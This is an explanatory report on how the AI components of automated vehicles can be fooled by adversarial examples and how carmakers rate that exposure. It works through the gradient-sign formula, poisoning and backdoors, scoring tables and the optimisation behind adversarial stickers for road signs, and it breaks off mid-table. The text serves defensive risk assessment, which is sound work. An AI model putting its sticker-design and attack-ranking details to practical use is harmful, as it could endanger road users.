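# Which automated driving functions are exposed to adversarial attacks on their AI components

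## Which parts of an automated vehicle use AI, and how can they be attacked?

Automated driving ranges from systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver watches the road to taxis with no driver. Many of these functions depend on machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a program's internal values, called parameters, on a large collection of labelled examples until the program's answers are mostly right. The result is a trained model, which can recognise a pedestrian, for example, without anyone having written out the rules for doing so.

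An attacker can make a trained model produce a wrong output by making a small, carefully chosen change to its input, sometimes one too small for a person to notice. Researchers call this an adversarial attack or evasion attack, and they call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) cites work on attacks against traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane detection, laser-based perception and the prediction of other vehicles' paths. Automated driving functions differ in their exposure, meaning how easily an outsider can reach and change their inputs. For example, an outsider can more easily alter a road sign, which stands in public, than what the driver-monitoring camera sees inside the vehicle.

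### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a chain that runs from sensing through perception, prediction and planning to control. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021) mapped where AI is used in that chain for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Parts of the map are now out of date. Because carmakers publish little about their software, the map also relies mainly on academic research and may not match what any particular car uses.

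Suppose a car enters a village. A speed limit sign stands at the roadside, a van blocks part of the lane, and a woman is walking towards the kerb.

An automated vehicle first senses its surroundings by turning light, laser reflections and radio echoes into numbers. A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels and is useful to about 100 metres. It is cheap and captures the colours of signs and traffic lights, but it measures distance poorly and works less well in rain, fog and sudden changes of light. Lidar, which illuminates the scene with lasers, reaches about 200 metres and produces precise three-dimensional points without colour. Radar works well in bad weather and measures how fast objects approach, but it is poor at separating objects that are side by side. Very often, software merges data from several of these sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

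Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, mostly using learned models. An object detector takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a label such as "van" or "pedestrian". It is usually a convolutional neural network, a model whose layers of small filters are set by training and respond to edges, then shapes, then whole objects. Traffic sign recognition finds the position and meaning of each sign in camera images. Signs can be harder to detect than vans because these networks compress the image as they process it, which can erase a small sign. Dede and colleagues also point out that recognition gets worse when a branch or a sticker covers part of a sign, even without an attacker.

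Lane detection uses images to determine the course of the lane ahead. In 2021 it still relied largely on hand-designed image processing, which had proved reliable over decades, but developers were already moving it to deep learning. Localisation matches sensor data and satellite positioning to a map to determine the car's position and heading.

All this describes a single moment. Tracking software gives the van and the woman each an identifier, keeps it from frame to frame, and estimates their speed and direction. Behaviour prediction then uses these recent movements to forecast the paths each road user is likely to follow, such as whether the woman will stop at the kerb. Older methods extrapolated with statistical motion models. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, consider complex machine learning the most promising approach, because road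 users react to one another and a forecast has to treat them jointly.

Planning uses the scene, the forecasts and the destination to produce a trajectory. Finding the route through the road network is a shortest-path problem that classical algorithms solve well without learning. Choosing a manoeuvre (wait behind the van, or pass it) and plotting the exact path around it are less well-defined problems. Dede and colleagues judged learned planners too immature for commercial cars in 2021, but in 2024 Fernández Llorca and colleagues, including three of the same authors, described end-to-end deep learning as becoming predominant in planning. Some developers go further and train a single model to turn camera images into steering commands.

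Control, the last stage, converts the trajectory into steering, accelerator and brake commands. A typical controller repeatedly measures the difference between the car's planned and actual speed and corrects it. Control relies less on learned models than any earlier stage does.

The driver monitoring system runs alongside the chain. It uses data from cabin sensors, such as images of the driver's face, to assess whether the driver is attentive and able to take over. Carmakers first introduced it to detect fatigue from signs such as blink rate and to warn the driver.

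Machine learning is therefore used most in the early stages of the chain, which take in data from the vehicle's surroundings. The number of steps an error then passes through depends on the function. Dede and colleagues broke eight driving functions down into thirteen tasks. Collision avoidance uses seven of them, while traffic sign recognition uses only two, so a misread sign passes through few steps before it becomes the function's output.

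### Who corrects an error

The effect of a wrong AI output on the car depends on who is there to correct it. The common scale of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineers' association SAE International maintains as J3016. The table follows the public chart in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE. The last column explains what the division of roles between driver and system means for an error.

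| SAE level | What the feature does | Who corrects an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns, or assists for a moment | The driver, who is driving |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | The driver, who must supervise constantly |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed together | The driver, who must supervise constantly |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives under limited conditions | The system, until it requests a takeover; then the driver |
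| 4, high automation | Drives under limited conditions, with no takeover by a person | The system |
| 5, full automation | Drives under all conditions | The system |

Level 3 poses a particular security problem because the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road and has to drive only when the feature requests it. If an attack causes an AI component to produce a wrong output with high confidence, the feature may not make that request.

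A level applies to the feature that is switched on rather than to the car, so one vehicle can operate at several levels on a single trip. The level also defines the human's role regardless of how that person behaves, so under SAE's definition a driver who stops watching the road at level 1 is still the driver. Driver monitoring is therefore especially important at the lower levels, where a human is the safeguard against every error in the table's first three rows.

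PAVE lists automatic emergency braking under level 0, while SAE leaves it and lane keeping assistance outside the taxonomy because both intervene only momentarily. Both remain relevant to attacks because they may share hardware and software with the automated features. The wording of the taxonomy may change, because the international standards body ISO lists its edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

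### Why a small change can flip an output

To a model, an image is a long list of numbers. Call the list x, the correct label y and the model f. During training, a quantity called the loss, L, measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one, and the training procedure changes the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker does the reverse. He leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change δ to the image that drives the loss up, while keeping the change to every pixel within a small limit ε:

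maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The quickest way to find such a change uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise the loss or lower it. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

This is the fast gradient sign method. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and bring the image back within the limit after each one. As written, the attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the particular wrong label the attacker wants.

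*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) uses a linear classifier, a very simple model, to explain why tiny changes can be enough to fool a model. An invented example illustrates the argument. The classifier receives a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero and "something else" if it is below zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign scores +0.5.

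The attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount (assuming none is already fully black or white). Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, from +0.5 to −0.5. The system no longer detects the stop sign, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range.

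Random noise of the same size would shift the total by only about 0.01, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. The attack does harm because it chooses the sign of every change to push the total in the same direction. If the image had 100 pixels instead of 10,000, with the same weights, the attack would also shift the total by just 0.01. Models with more inputs are more exposed because more small changes can add up, and camera images have a very large number of inputs.

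Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described this as the generally accepted explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) compares rival explanations. The earliest held that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images, which ordinary data almost never reach. A later one blames "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right label well on ordinary images but stop being reliable once someone perturbs the image. Neither the cause nor the remedy is settled. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) review defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, and find that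 those that withstand attacks reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both.

### Kinds of attack

Evasion attacks happen when the model is in use. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, either to make the model worse in general or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a form of poisoning. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model gave the false label to any image with the patch and otherwise worked normally. A backdoor attacker must first alter the training data and later put the trigger in front of the model. Against a car, this means tampering with the data of a manufacturer or supplier, whereas an evasion attack can be made from the roadside. Poisoning that data is plausible, since Vassilev and colleagues cite work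 showing that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's structure and parameters, which is necessary to calculate the gradient. Researchers make this strong assumption largely to learn how a system performs against the worst possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may still be able to send the model inputs and study its outputs. Recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than a thousand queries. They suit online services better than cars, because a car shows its driver at most a speed limit, without a confidence score.

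The other black-box method is transfer. The attacker designs the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hopes it also works on the unknown target, which it often does. Several studies found that models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between categories, so an input that crosses the boundary in one may cross it in another. How often this happens depends on the surrogate's complexity and the target's own vulnerability. Transfer is never certain, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to fool a production car whose software is secret.

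Finally, attacks differ in where the attacker makes the change. A digital attack alters the data after the sensor has recorded them. When Dede and colleagues added a faint pattern across a whole image, a sign recognition model detected more than a hundred signs where there were two. To do this to a moving car, an attacker must first break into its computers, and may well then have simpler ways to cause harm. A physical attack changes objects, light or movement in the world, and the sensor records the change. The attacker can alter only the part of the image that the object fills, so he usually makes a visible change to a small area instead of an invisible one everywhere. The change also has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary. Dede and colleagues simulated this kind of attack by digitally adding a sticker-like patch to a "keep right" sign, which the model then classified as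 "priority road".

The sections that follow deal mainly with physical evasion, because it needs no access to the vehicle's computers.

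## How is the practical exposure of a driving function assessed?

A laboratory experiment can show that an attack fools a model, but to judge the danger on a road, an assessor also needs to know who could carry out the attack there, by what means, and what the car would then do. It helps to separate exposure, the attacker's access to the input, from severity, how bad the consequence is if the attack succeeds. Anyone can walk up to a speed limit sign, so the function that reads it is highly exposed, but the severity is low if the car only displays the limit to a driver who is watching the road. The brake controller has low exposure because an attacker would first have to break into the car's internal network to supply a false input, but the severity is high because that input could cause a crash.

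Safety engineers use the word exposure differently. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, it means how often a car is in a driving situation where a fault would be dangerous, such as overtaking on a country road.

### What an assessor needs to find out

An assessment naturally starts with whether an outsider can reach the function's input. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024), a work-in-progress paper, reviews fourteen evasion attacks relevant to automated driving and lists four things that such attacks may require: the model's parameters, its outputs, direct control of its input data, or a physical change to an object. A digital attack requires direct control. Marchiori and colleagues consider a physical change more realistic, but add that the attacker must know which road the target vehicle will take. That condition applies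 to an attack on a particular person's car, but an attacker willing to disrupt any passing car can choose any road.

Seven of the fourteen attacks target road signs, four target lidar, and none targets driver monitoring or behaviour prediction. The list is short and reflects what researchers chose to study as well as what attackers could reach.

The assessor then considers what the attacker must know. Even in a black-box attack that relies on queries, the attacker would first have to obtain the target vehicle's recognition system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the models in production vehicles to be proprietary, and therefore black boxes to an attacker unless someone leaks them. However, they also cite a study in which researchers copied AI components by observing the data that moved between pieces of hardware. Marchiori and colleagues regard restricted access to the model as the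 best protection until better defences exist, though they admit this is "security by obscurity".

A surrogate model reduces the knowledge an attacker needs, but how much depends on the attacker's aim. Targeted attacks transfer less well to unseen models than untargeted ones. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a similar pattern for whole driving systems. The study fed adversarial examples to several driving agents, the programs that drive a simulated car, while they were driving. Attacks that wrongly stopped the vehicle often worked on different agents, whereas other aims needed more work on each agent. An attacker who wants to block a road may therefore need to know less than one who wants a car to swerve at a chosen moment.

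Practical exposure also depends on whether an attack works on the road, where it may have to withstand changes in distance, angle and light, as well as software that compares many frames before accepting a result. The attack's cost and visibility matter too. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) describes a laser attack with a high success rate in experiments. Few attackers would be likely to choose it, because the equipment costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and stands in full view on the street.

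An assessor should also ask whether a simpler attack would do the same harm. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, without knowing anything about machine learning. An adversarial sticker might fool only automated vehicles, while people see an ordinary sign with a mark on it and leave it in place for weeks. That could be an advantage to an attacker, but the harm it adds is much smaller than the whole harm of a missed stop sign.

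Finally, the assessor works out who would correct the error, which depends on the SAE level. Marchiori and colleagues suggest that at level 3 an attacker with limited knowledge of the model would be easier to detect, so the driver could take over. They did not test this experimentally, and it is doubtful because the system may not request a takeover if it assigns high confidence to a wrong output. They argue more convincingly that the more tasks a car automates, the more components an attacker can try to disrupt with a generic attack, even if he cannot control the exact result.

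### How close to a road the evidence comes

Published attacks differ in how realistic their tests were. Fernández Llorca and colleagues sort them into four levels of concreteness:

- Level I: researchers have shown the weakness in a type of algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
- Level II: they have shown it on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs.
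- Level III: they have also shown it in a vehicle or a similar testbed.
- Level IV: someone has reported it in a vehicle on the road.

Most of the evasion attacks they list are at level II, including graffiti that changes how a model classifies a sign, objects that hide something from lidar, and lines on the road that make an end-to-end model steer wrongly. One attack on traffic signs reached level III. The only entries that touch level IV are incidents such as a Tesla's crash with a truck, which they think probably involved no attacker. Among poisoning attacks, a backdoor in lane detection reached level III on a small test vehicle, and the rest stayed at level II. They knew of no real poisoning incident.

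The levels describe the state of the evidence, not the difficulty of the attack. An attack can remain at level II because nobody has paid for a car to test it on, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a weakness can appear at level III or IV even if nobody has studied it at a lower level. Level III also covers both a model car in a laboratory and a production car on a closed track, so an assessor learns more from measurements on cars that are on sale than from the level alone.

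In a wider review, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, two members of the same team, Grosse and Alahi (2024), covered more than 170 papers on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and the unauthorised copying of models. They introduced separate qualitative measures for exposure and severity, to distinguish an attacker's reach from the harm he could do. They concluded that the field badly needs more realistic security evaluations, and called for more work on transfer and on whole systems, two of the points on which a judgment about a production car depends most.

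### Scoring which attack someone would choose

Chakraborty and Chen, of the University of California, Irvine, surveyed 56 papers, published between 2017 and 2023, on physical attacks against perception, and sorted the methods into eight types. For each type, they tried to quantify the likelihood that someone will use it in real life, which they call "daily-life risk". This measure leaves out severity, so it is closer to exposure than to risk in the usual sense.

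They named seven properties that affect this likelihood: the knowledge the attacker needs, effectiveness, robustness to changing conditions, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers tested the attack on a component, in simulation or on a complete vehicle. In their first assessment they scored only deployment, stealth and cost. Each received 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with the higher value for whatever suits the attacker, and they multiplied the three values:

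score = deployment × stealth × cost

A patch on an object is easy to deploy (1), only moderately stealthy because its pattern looks odd (2/3), and cheap (1), so its score is 1 × 2/3 × 1, or 0.67.

| Type of attack | Deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | Easy (1) | High (1) | Low (1) | 1 |
| Patch on an object | Easy (1) | Medium (2/3) | Low (1) | 0.67 |
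| Camouflage over a whole object | Medium (2/3) | Medium (2/3) | Low (1) | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | Easy (1) | High (1) | High (1/3) | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Hard (1/3) | Low (1/3) | Medium (2/3) | 0.07 |
| Projected light; laser or infrared light; sound | Hard (1/3) | Low (1/3) | High (1/3) | 0.04 each |

The printed image comes first because it needs only a printer and could pass for a roadside advertisement. A model that relies on camera images alone has difficulty distinguishing a flat picture of a person from a real person, so the car might brake for the picture.

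The broad division in the table is plausible. Attacks with paper and stickers score well above attacks that need electronic equipment beside the road, and a small change in the scores would not reverse that. The order within the top half is less certain. Chakraborty and Chen assigned the values themselves and say that real ones would require a user study. If they had rated the cost of a 3D object as medium instead of high, its score would have doubled to 0.67 and tied with the patch.

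The score is also not a probability, although it is written as one. A score of 1 cannot mean that someone is certain to carry out the attack. More important for a driving function, the three scored properties do not include the attack's effectiveness. A printed pedestrian would still get a perfect score if it had no effect on any car on sale. Other schemes do include effectiveness. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for attacks on AI systems of all kinds, calculates its score from feasibility, impact and the attack's measured success rate.

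### Threat analysis and risk assessment

Carmakers have a more formal procedure, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It is specified in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, published in August 2021. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to the procedure, lists seven activities, which the example of a speed limit sign can illustrate.

The assessor identifies the assets, the things worth protecting. For sign recognition, one asset is the speed limit that the function passes on, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it. The assessor also describes a damage scenario, the harm that could follow if that property is lost. For example, the car could drive through a village at 80 km/h and hit someone.

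The next step is to write threat scenarios, which describe how someone could compromise the asset, for instance by altering a sign so that the function reports the wrong speed limit. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021), which revises a risk model that several carmakers and suppliers use, points out that this approach separates actions from their consequences. The same damage can result from a sticker, a hacked map or a software fault.

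The assessor then rates the impact of the damage scenario on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy). The safety rating has to follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023).

Attack path analysis breaks each threat scenario down into the steps an attacker would take. For the altered sign, one path uses a surrogate model and a printed sticker, and another begins with stealing the manufacturer's model. The assessor rates the attack feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests, as an example, using the highest rating, since an attacker can be expected to take the easiest path.

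The assessor combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, using a matrix or a formula. Finally, the company decides what to do about the risk. It can avoid the risk (for instance by dropping the function), reduce it with technical measures, share it with another party, or retain it. The company has to set cybersecurity goals if it reduces the risk, and record its decision in a written claim if it shares or retains the risk.

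Researchers have used the same ratings to compare attacks in the literature. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on camera-based sensing, rates 35 attack papers from 1 to 4 for impact and for feasibility, and combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. It also provides an online tool for retracing the ratings.

### A worked example: a sticker on a sign

The standard leaves open how to rate feasibility and describes three example approaches. The most detailed one measures attack potential, the effort an attacker needs to succeed. The assessor scores five factors and adds up the points. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, reproduce the scale:

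| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week 0; 1 month 1; 6 months 4 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

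More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The published versions of the scale differ for attacks that take longer than six months. Röttgermann and colleagues give 10 points to an attack that takes three years, while *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives 19 points to any attack over six months.

Suppose an attacker wants to put a sticker on a speed limit sign so that cars misread it. He designs the sticker using published methods and a freely available surrogate model. An assessor might allow him a month (1 point) and assume that he is proficient in machine learning but not an expert (3) and needs only public information (0). The sign stands beside a public road, but he has to act when nobody is watching, so the window of opportunity is easy (1). A computer and a printer are standard equipment (0). The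 total is 5, well inside the band for high feasibility.

If the surrogate does not work, the attacker needs the manufacturer's own model. If the assessor then changes only the knowledge factor, the result depends on how well the manufacturer guards the model. The total rises to 12 if the information is confidential, which is still rated high, and to 16 if it is strictly confidential, which is rated medium. In practice the other factors would change too, because extracting a model from a car takes more time, more skill and better tools. The table shows such a rating next to the original one. The last column shows how a more cautious assessor would rate the surrogate attack, with every factor moved up one step.

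| Factor | Surrogate is enough | Manufacturer's model needed | Surrogate, cautious assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 month: 1 | 6 months: 4 | 6 months: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
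| Total | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Attack feasibility | High | Very low | Low |

If an attack requires the proprietary model, its feasibility rating drops from the top of the scale to the bottom. But if attackers can also use a surrogate model, an assessor who takes the highest rating among the attack paths still rates the threat scenario's feasibility as high. Keeping the model secret therefore protects the car only to the extent that stickers designed on surrogates fail against the car's own model.

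The five factors cannot show whether an attack works, which has to be tested. The points measure the effort behind a successful attack, so an assessor who enters 5 has already assumed that the sticker works on the target car. A cautious assessor who doubts this might reason that the attacker would have to buy or rent the same model of car, learn something about its camera, and test the sticker for months in different light. Each of these assumptions is defensible, and together they lower the rating from high to low. Measured success on production cars is therefore the most useful evidence for this rating.

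The scale also gives little indication of whether an easier attack would achieve the same result. Covering the sign with a bag needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so it scores about 1 point and rates as high feasibility, the same as the sticker. The high band covers fourteen possible totals, compared with six for medium and five for low, and it does not distinguish a fairly easy attack from one that anybody could carry out in a minute.

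To determine risk, the assessor needs the attack's impact as well as its feasibility. The impact might be negligible or moderate if the car only displays the false limit and the driver controls the speed, but it could be severe if a driverless taxi adopts that limit as its own speed. With the same sticker and feasibility rating, the taxi would have the higher risk value.

### Joining the analysis of attacks to the analysis of faults

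A model that misreads an altered sign may also misread a dirty one, and the car could react the same way, but manufacturers usually examine the two cases under different standards. For faults, ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The assessor rates each hazard by severity, exposure in the safety engineer's sense, and controllability, which is how well the driver or others could still prevent harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the safety requirements must be.

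*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two procedures for camera-based perception in vehicles of at least SAE level 3. Both analyses start from the same description of the system, which turns camera images into a list of objects or a labelled image and passes the result to the planner. The safety analysis then identifies malfunctions, and the security analysis identifies assets. Pavlitska and colleagues keep three assets that the weaknesses of neural networks affect directly, namely the integrity of sensor data, the behaviour of the network and the perception outputs. They derive hazards from the malfunctions and threat scenarios from the assets, rate both, and finish with safety goals and decisions on how to treat the security risks.

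In one of their threat scenarios, an attacker places a specially made object in the scene to disturb the sensor data. They rate the feasibility as medium, because the attacker needs physical access, and the risk as high. In another, a sticker on a vehicle causes the network to detect an empty road. They rate the impact as high because a crash is possible, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the risk as high. They recommend reducing both risks by training the network to be more robust and, for the object, also by detecting the attack. They rate an object of unrealistic shape as low in feasibility and medium in risk, because a system that checks whether its outputs are plausible could detect it.

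On the safety side, they give a misclassification caused by adversarial input the worst controllability class, because a car at SAE level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. For the same error in a level 2 car, an assessor could argue for a better class, because a supervising driver might still brake.

The joint procedure makes it easier to see that one measure, such as more robust training, can serve both purposes. However, how often a car meets a dangerous situation matters much more for random faults than for attacks, because a random fault has to coincide with the situation. An attacker can wait for the situation or go where it is common, so a low exposure rating under ISO 26262 offers little reassurance about a deliberate attack.

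### Where assessors can disagree

All these ratings depend on judgment. Pavlitska and colleagues state that they assigned their risk levels themselves, without incident data or a panel of experts to check them. They rated the feasibility of placing a sticker on a vehicle as medium because the attacker must get close to the vehicle. On the attack-potential scale, getting close to something in a public place adds 1 point for an easy window of opportunity or 4 for a moderate one, and neither is enough on its own to lower an attack's feasibility to medium.

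The window of opportunity also causes difficulty in ordinary vehicle security. Lautenbach and colleagues report that unclear guidance on such factors leads to long discussions and inconsistent results between groups, and that practitioners had singled out this factor as a particular problem. It combines how near the attacker has to be with how long he has access. Lautenbach and colleagues adopt a proposal to rate the two separately. This makes sense for a road sign, for example, because the attacker has to stand right beside it but can come back on any night of the year.

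The choice of approach also affects the result. Besides attack potential, the standard allows ratings based on a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities or on the attack vector alone, which can be network, adjacent, local or physical. The attack vector approach rates more remote attacks as more feasible, because an attack over the internet can reach many cars from anywhere. An assessor who classifies the sticker as a physical attack would therefore have to give it the lowest rating, although it scored high feasibility in the worked example. It is also unclear whether "physical" is the right class, since the attacker touches the sign and never the car. The categories suit attacks that plug a device into a vehicle better than attacks that change what its sensors detect.

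Röttgermann and colleagues also expect the three approaches to give different ratings. They compared two closely related point systems, the attack-potential scale and the older HEAVENS scale, which leaves out elapsed time. The ratings matched for 189 of the 256 combinations of the four factors the scales share, and differed by one level for the other 67. The comparison probably overstates their agreement, because elapsed time was calculated from the other four factors. It also assumed that both assessors had chosen the same values. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to differ there too, and note that a point system cannot remove that uncertainty.

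Researchers disagree most about poisoning. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of uploading manipulated images into a training dataset as high. Marchiori and colleagues left poisoning out of their review because they expect car companies to produce their own training data and check it by hand. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think a model with generally degraded accuracy is unlikely to reach production, since tests would reveal the problem, but that a manufacturer could easily overlook a backdoor. These ratings differ mainly because the researchers assume different sources of training data, and carmakers seldom publish where their data come from.

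## What makes traffic sign recognition an exposed target?

Researchers attack road signs partly because experiments on them cost little. The stronger reasons why traffic sign recognition is exposed concern the signs and the software that recognizes them, though some of these reasons are better supported than others.

### Why signs are easy to reach and copy

An attacker can reach most road signs without touching a car, although signs on gantries above motorways are harder to reach. This is partly why Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose road signs for their experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which later researchers still use as their main reference. Some attacks need no real sign. In an appearing attack, a picture on a billboard or the back of a van can make the system detect a sign where there is none.

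Signs are also flat, fixed in place and standardised. In the camera image, a flat object mostly grows and tilts as the car approaches, so an attacker can simulate the approach on a computer. National rules set each sign's shape, colours and size, so anyone can print a copy and test an attack on it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Outline of Deception* that standard dimensions make patches cut to a sign's outline easier to use on a large scale.

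However, sign standards differ between countries. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model that generates images from text to make pictures that a detector would mistake for signs. In simulation, the pictures passed for stop signs in 82.2% of cases, but for Chinese speed limit signs in only 14.6%. The rate for the Chinese signs rose when the researchers gave the model extra guidance on style. Standardisation could also help defenders. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the standard designs so that patches fool models less easily, although a country that did this would have to replace its existing signs.

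A sign's meaning lies in its colours and symbols, which only a camera reads well. Radar can detect a metal plate but not the number painted on it. Lidar measures the plate's outline, which might help to confirm an octagonal stop sign, but speed limit signs for 30 and 80 have the same shape. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim et al., 2026) notes that cameras are often the only source of information for detecting signs. If the camera misses a van, radar may still detect it, but if the camera misreads a speed limit, neither radar nor lidar can correct the error, though a digital map can if it records the right limit.

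Attackers can easily obtain surrogate models. Researchers have published large collections of labelled sign images from Germany, the United States and China, and anyone can download a capable object detector. Ma and colleagues used a ready-made detector, YOLO v5, for stop signs and retrained it on a public Chinese dataset for speed limits. But an attack designed on one detector may not work on another. When Ma and colleagues tested an appearing attack from 2019, it succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for and in 0.5% to 20.4% of cases on seven others.

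A single altered sign exposes every passing car to the attack until somebody removes it, and the attacker can be far away by then. The sign may fool only a small share of those cars, because different makes use different software.

### How an attack on a sign is computed

The gradient method described earlier finds a change that fools a model on one image, and that change often fails on the next image as the car approaches. The attacker therefore looks for a single change that works well on average over many images. In the version used by Eykholt and colleagues, the task is to find the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

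λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over all i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The last term matters most. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ gives the sticker the same tilt and size as the sign in that picture. J measures how far the answer of the model f is from y*, the wrong label that the attacker wants, so a lower J is better for the attacker.

To see what the averaging does, suppose sticker A has J values of 0.1 from straight ahead, 3.0 from the side and 3.2 in shade, while sticker B has 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. An attacker who used only the first picture would choose A. The averages are 2.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so an attacker using the full method would choose B, which isn't the best possible sticker for any single view but works tolerably in all of them. Researchers call this approach expectation over transformation. Some simulate all the conditions on a computer. Eykholt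 and colleagues combined simulated changes with real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because simulation can miss physical effects.

M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones as large as the image. Multiplying δ by M erases every change outside the chosen area, including changes to the background, which the attacker cannot alter. The mask can also make the change look innocent, for example by giving it the shape of graffiti. Its position matters because a model relies on some parts of a sign more than on others. Eykholt and colleagues first computed a change over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured altering few pixels, and then placed the mask where the change was concentrated.

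The first term, λ‖M·δ‖, penalises large changes, and a higher λ gives a fainter pattern. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce accurately. For each colour in the sticker, it multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of these distances is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty. The attacker's search therefore tends towards colours that will look the same on paper as on the screen.

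### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues tested their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, on two classifiers they had built. A classifier only names the sign in an already cropped image. They trained the first on 17 types of American sign, and it identified 91% of its test images correctly. They trained the second on German signs, and it reached 95.7%, but they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign for the physical tests.

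They first photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the altered sign the intended wrong label and correctly identified an unaltered sign from the same position. The second condition excludes errors the model would have made anyway.

They then mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards a stop sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away, at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They classified every tenth video frame because they expected an automated vehicle to sample frames in a similar way and take a majority vote.

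| Change to the sign | Classifier | Success from 15 positions | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a whole stop sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Poster over a right-turn sign, altering only the arrow | American signs | 73.3% | Not tested |
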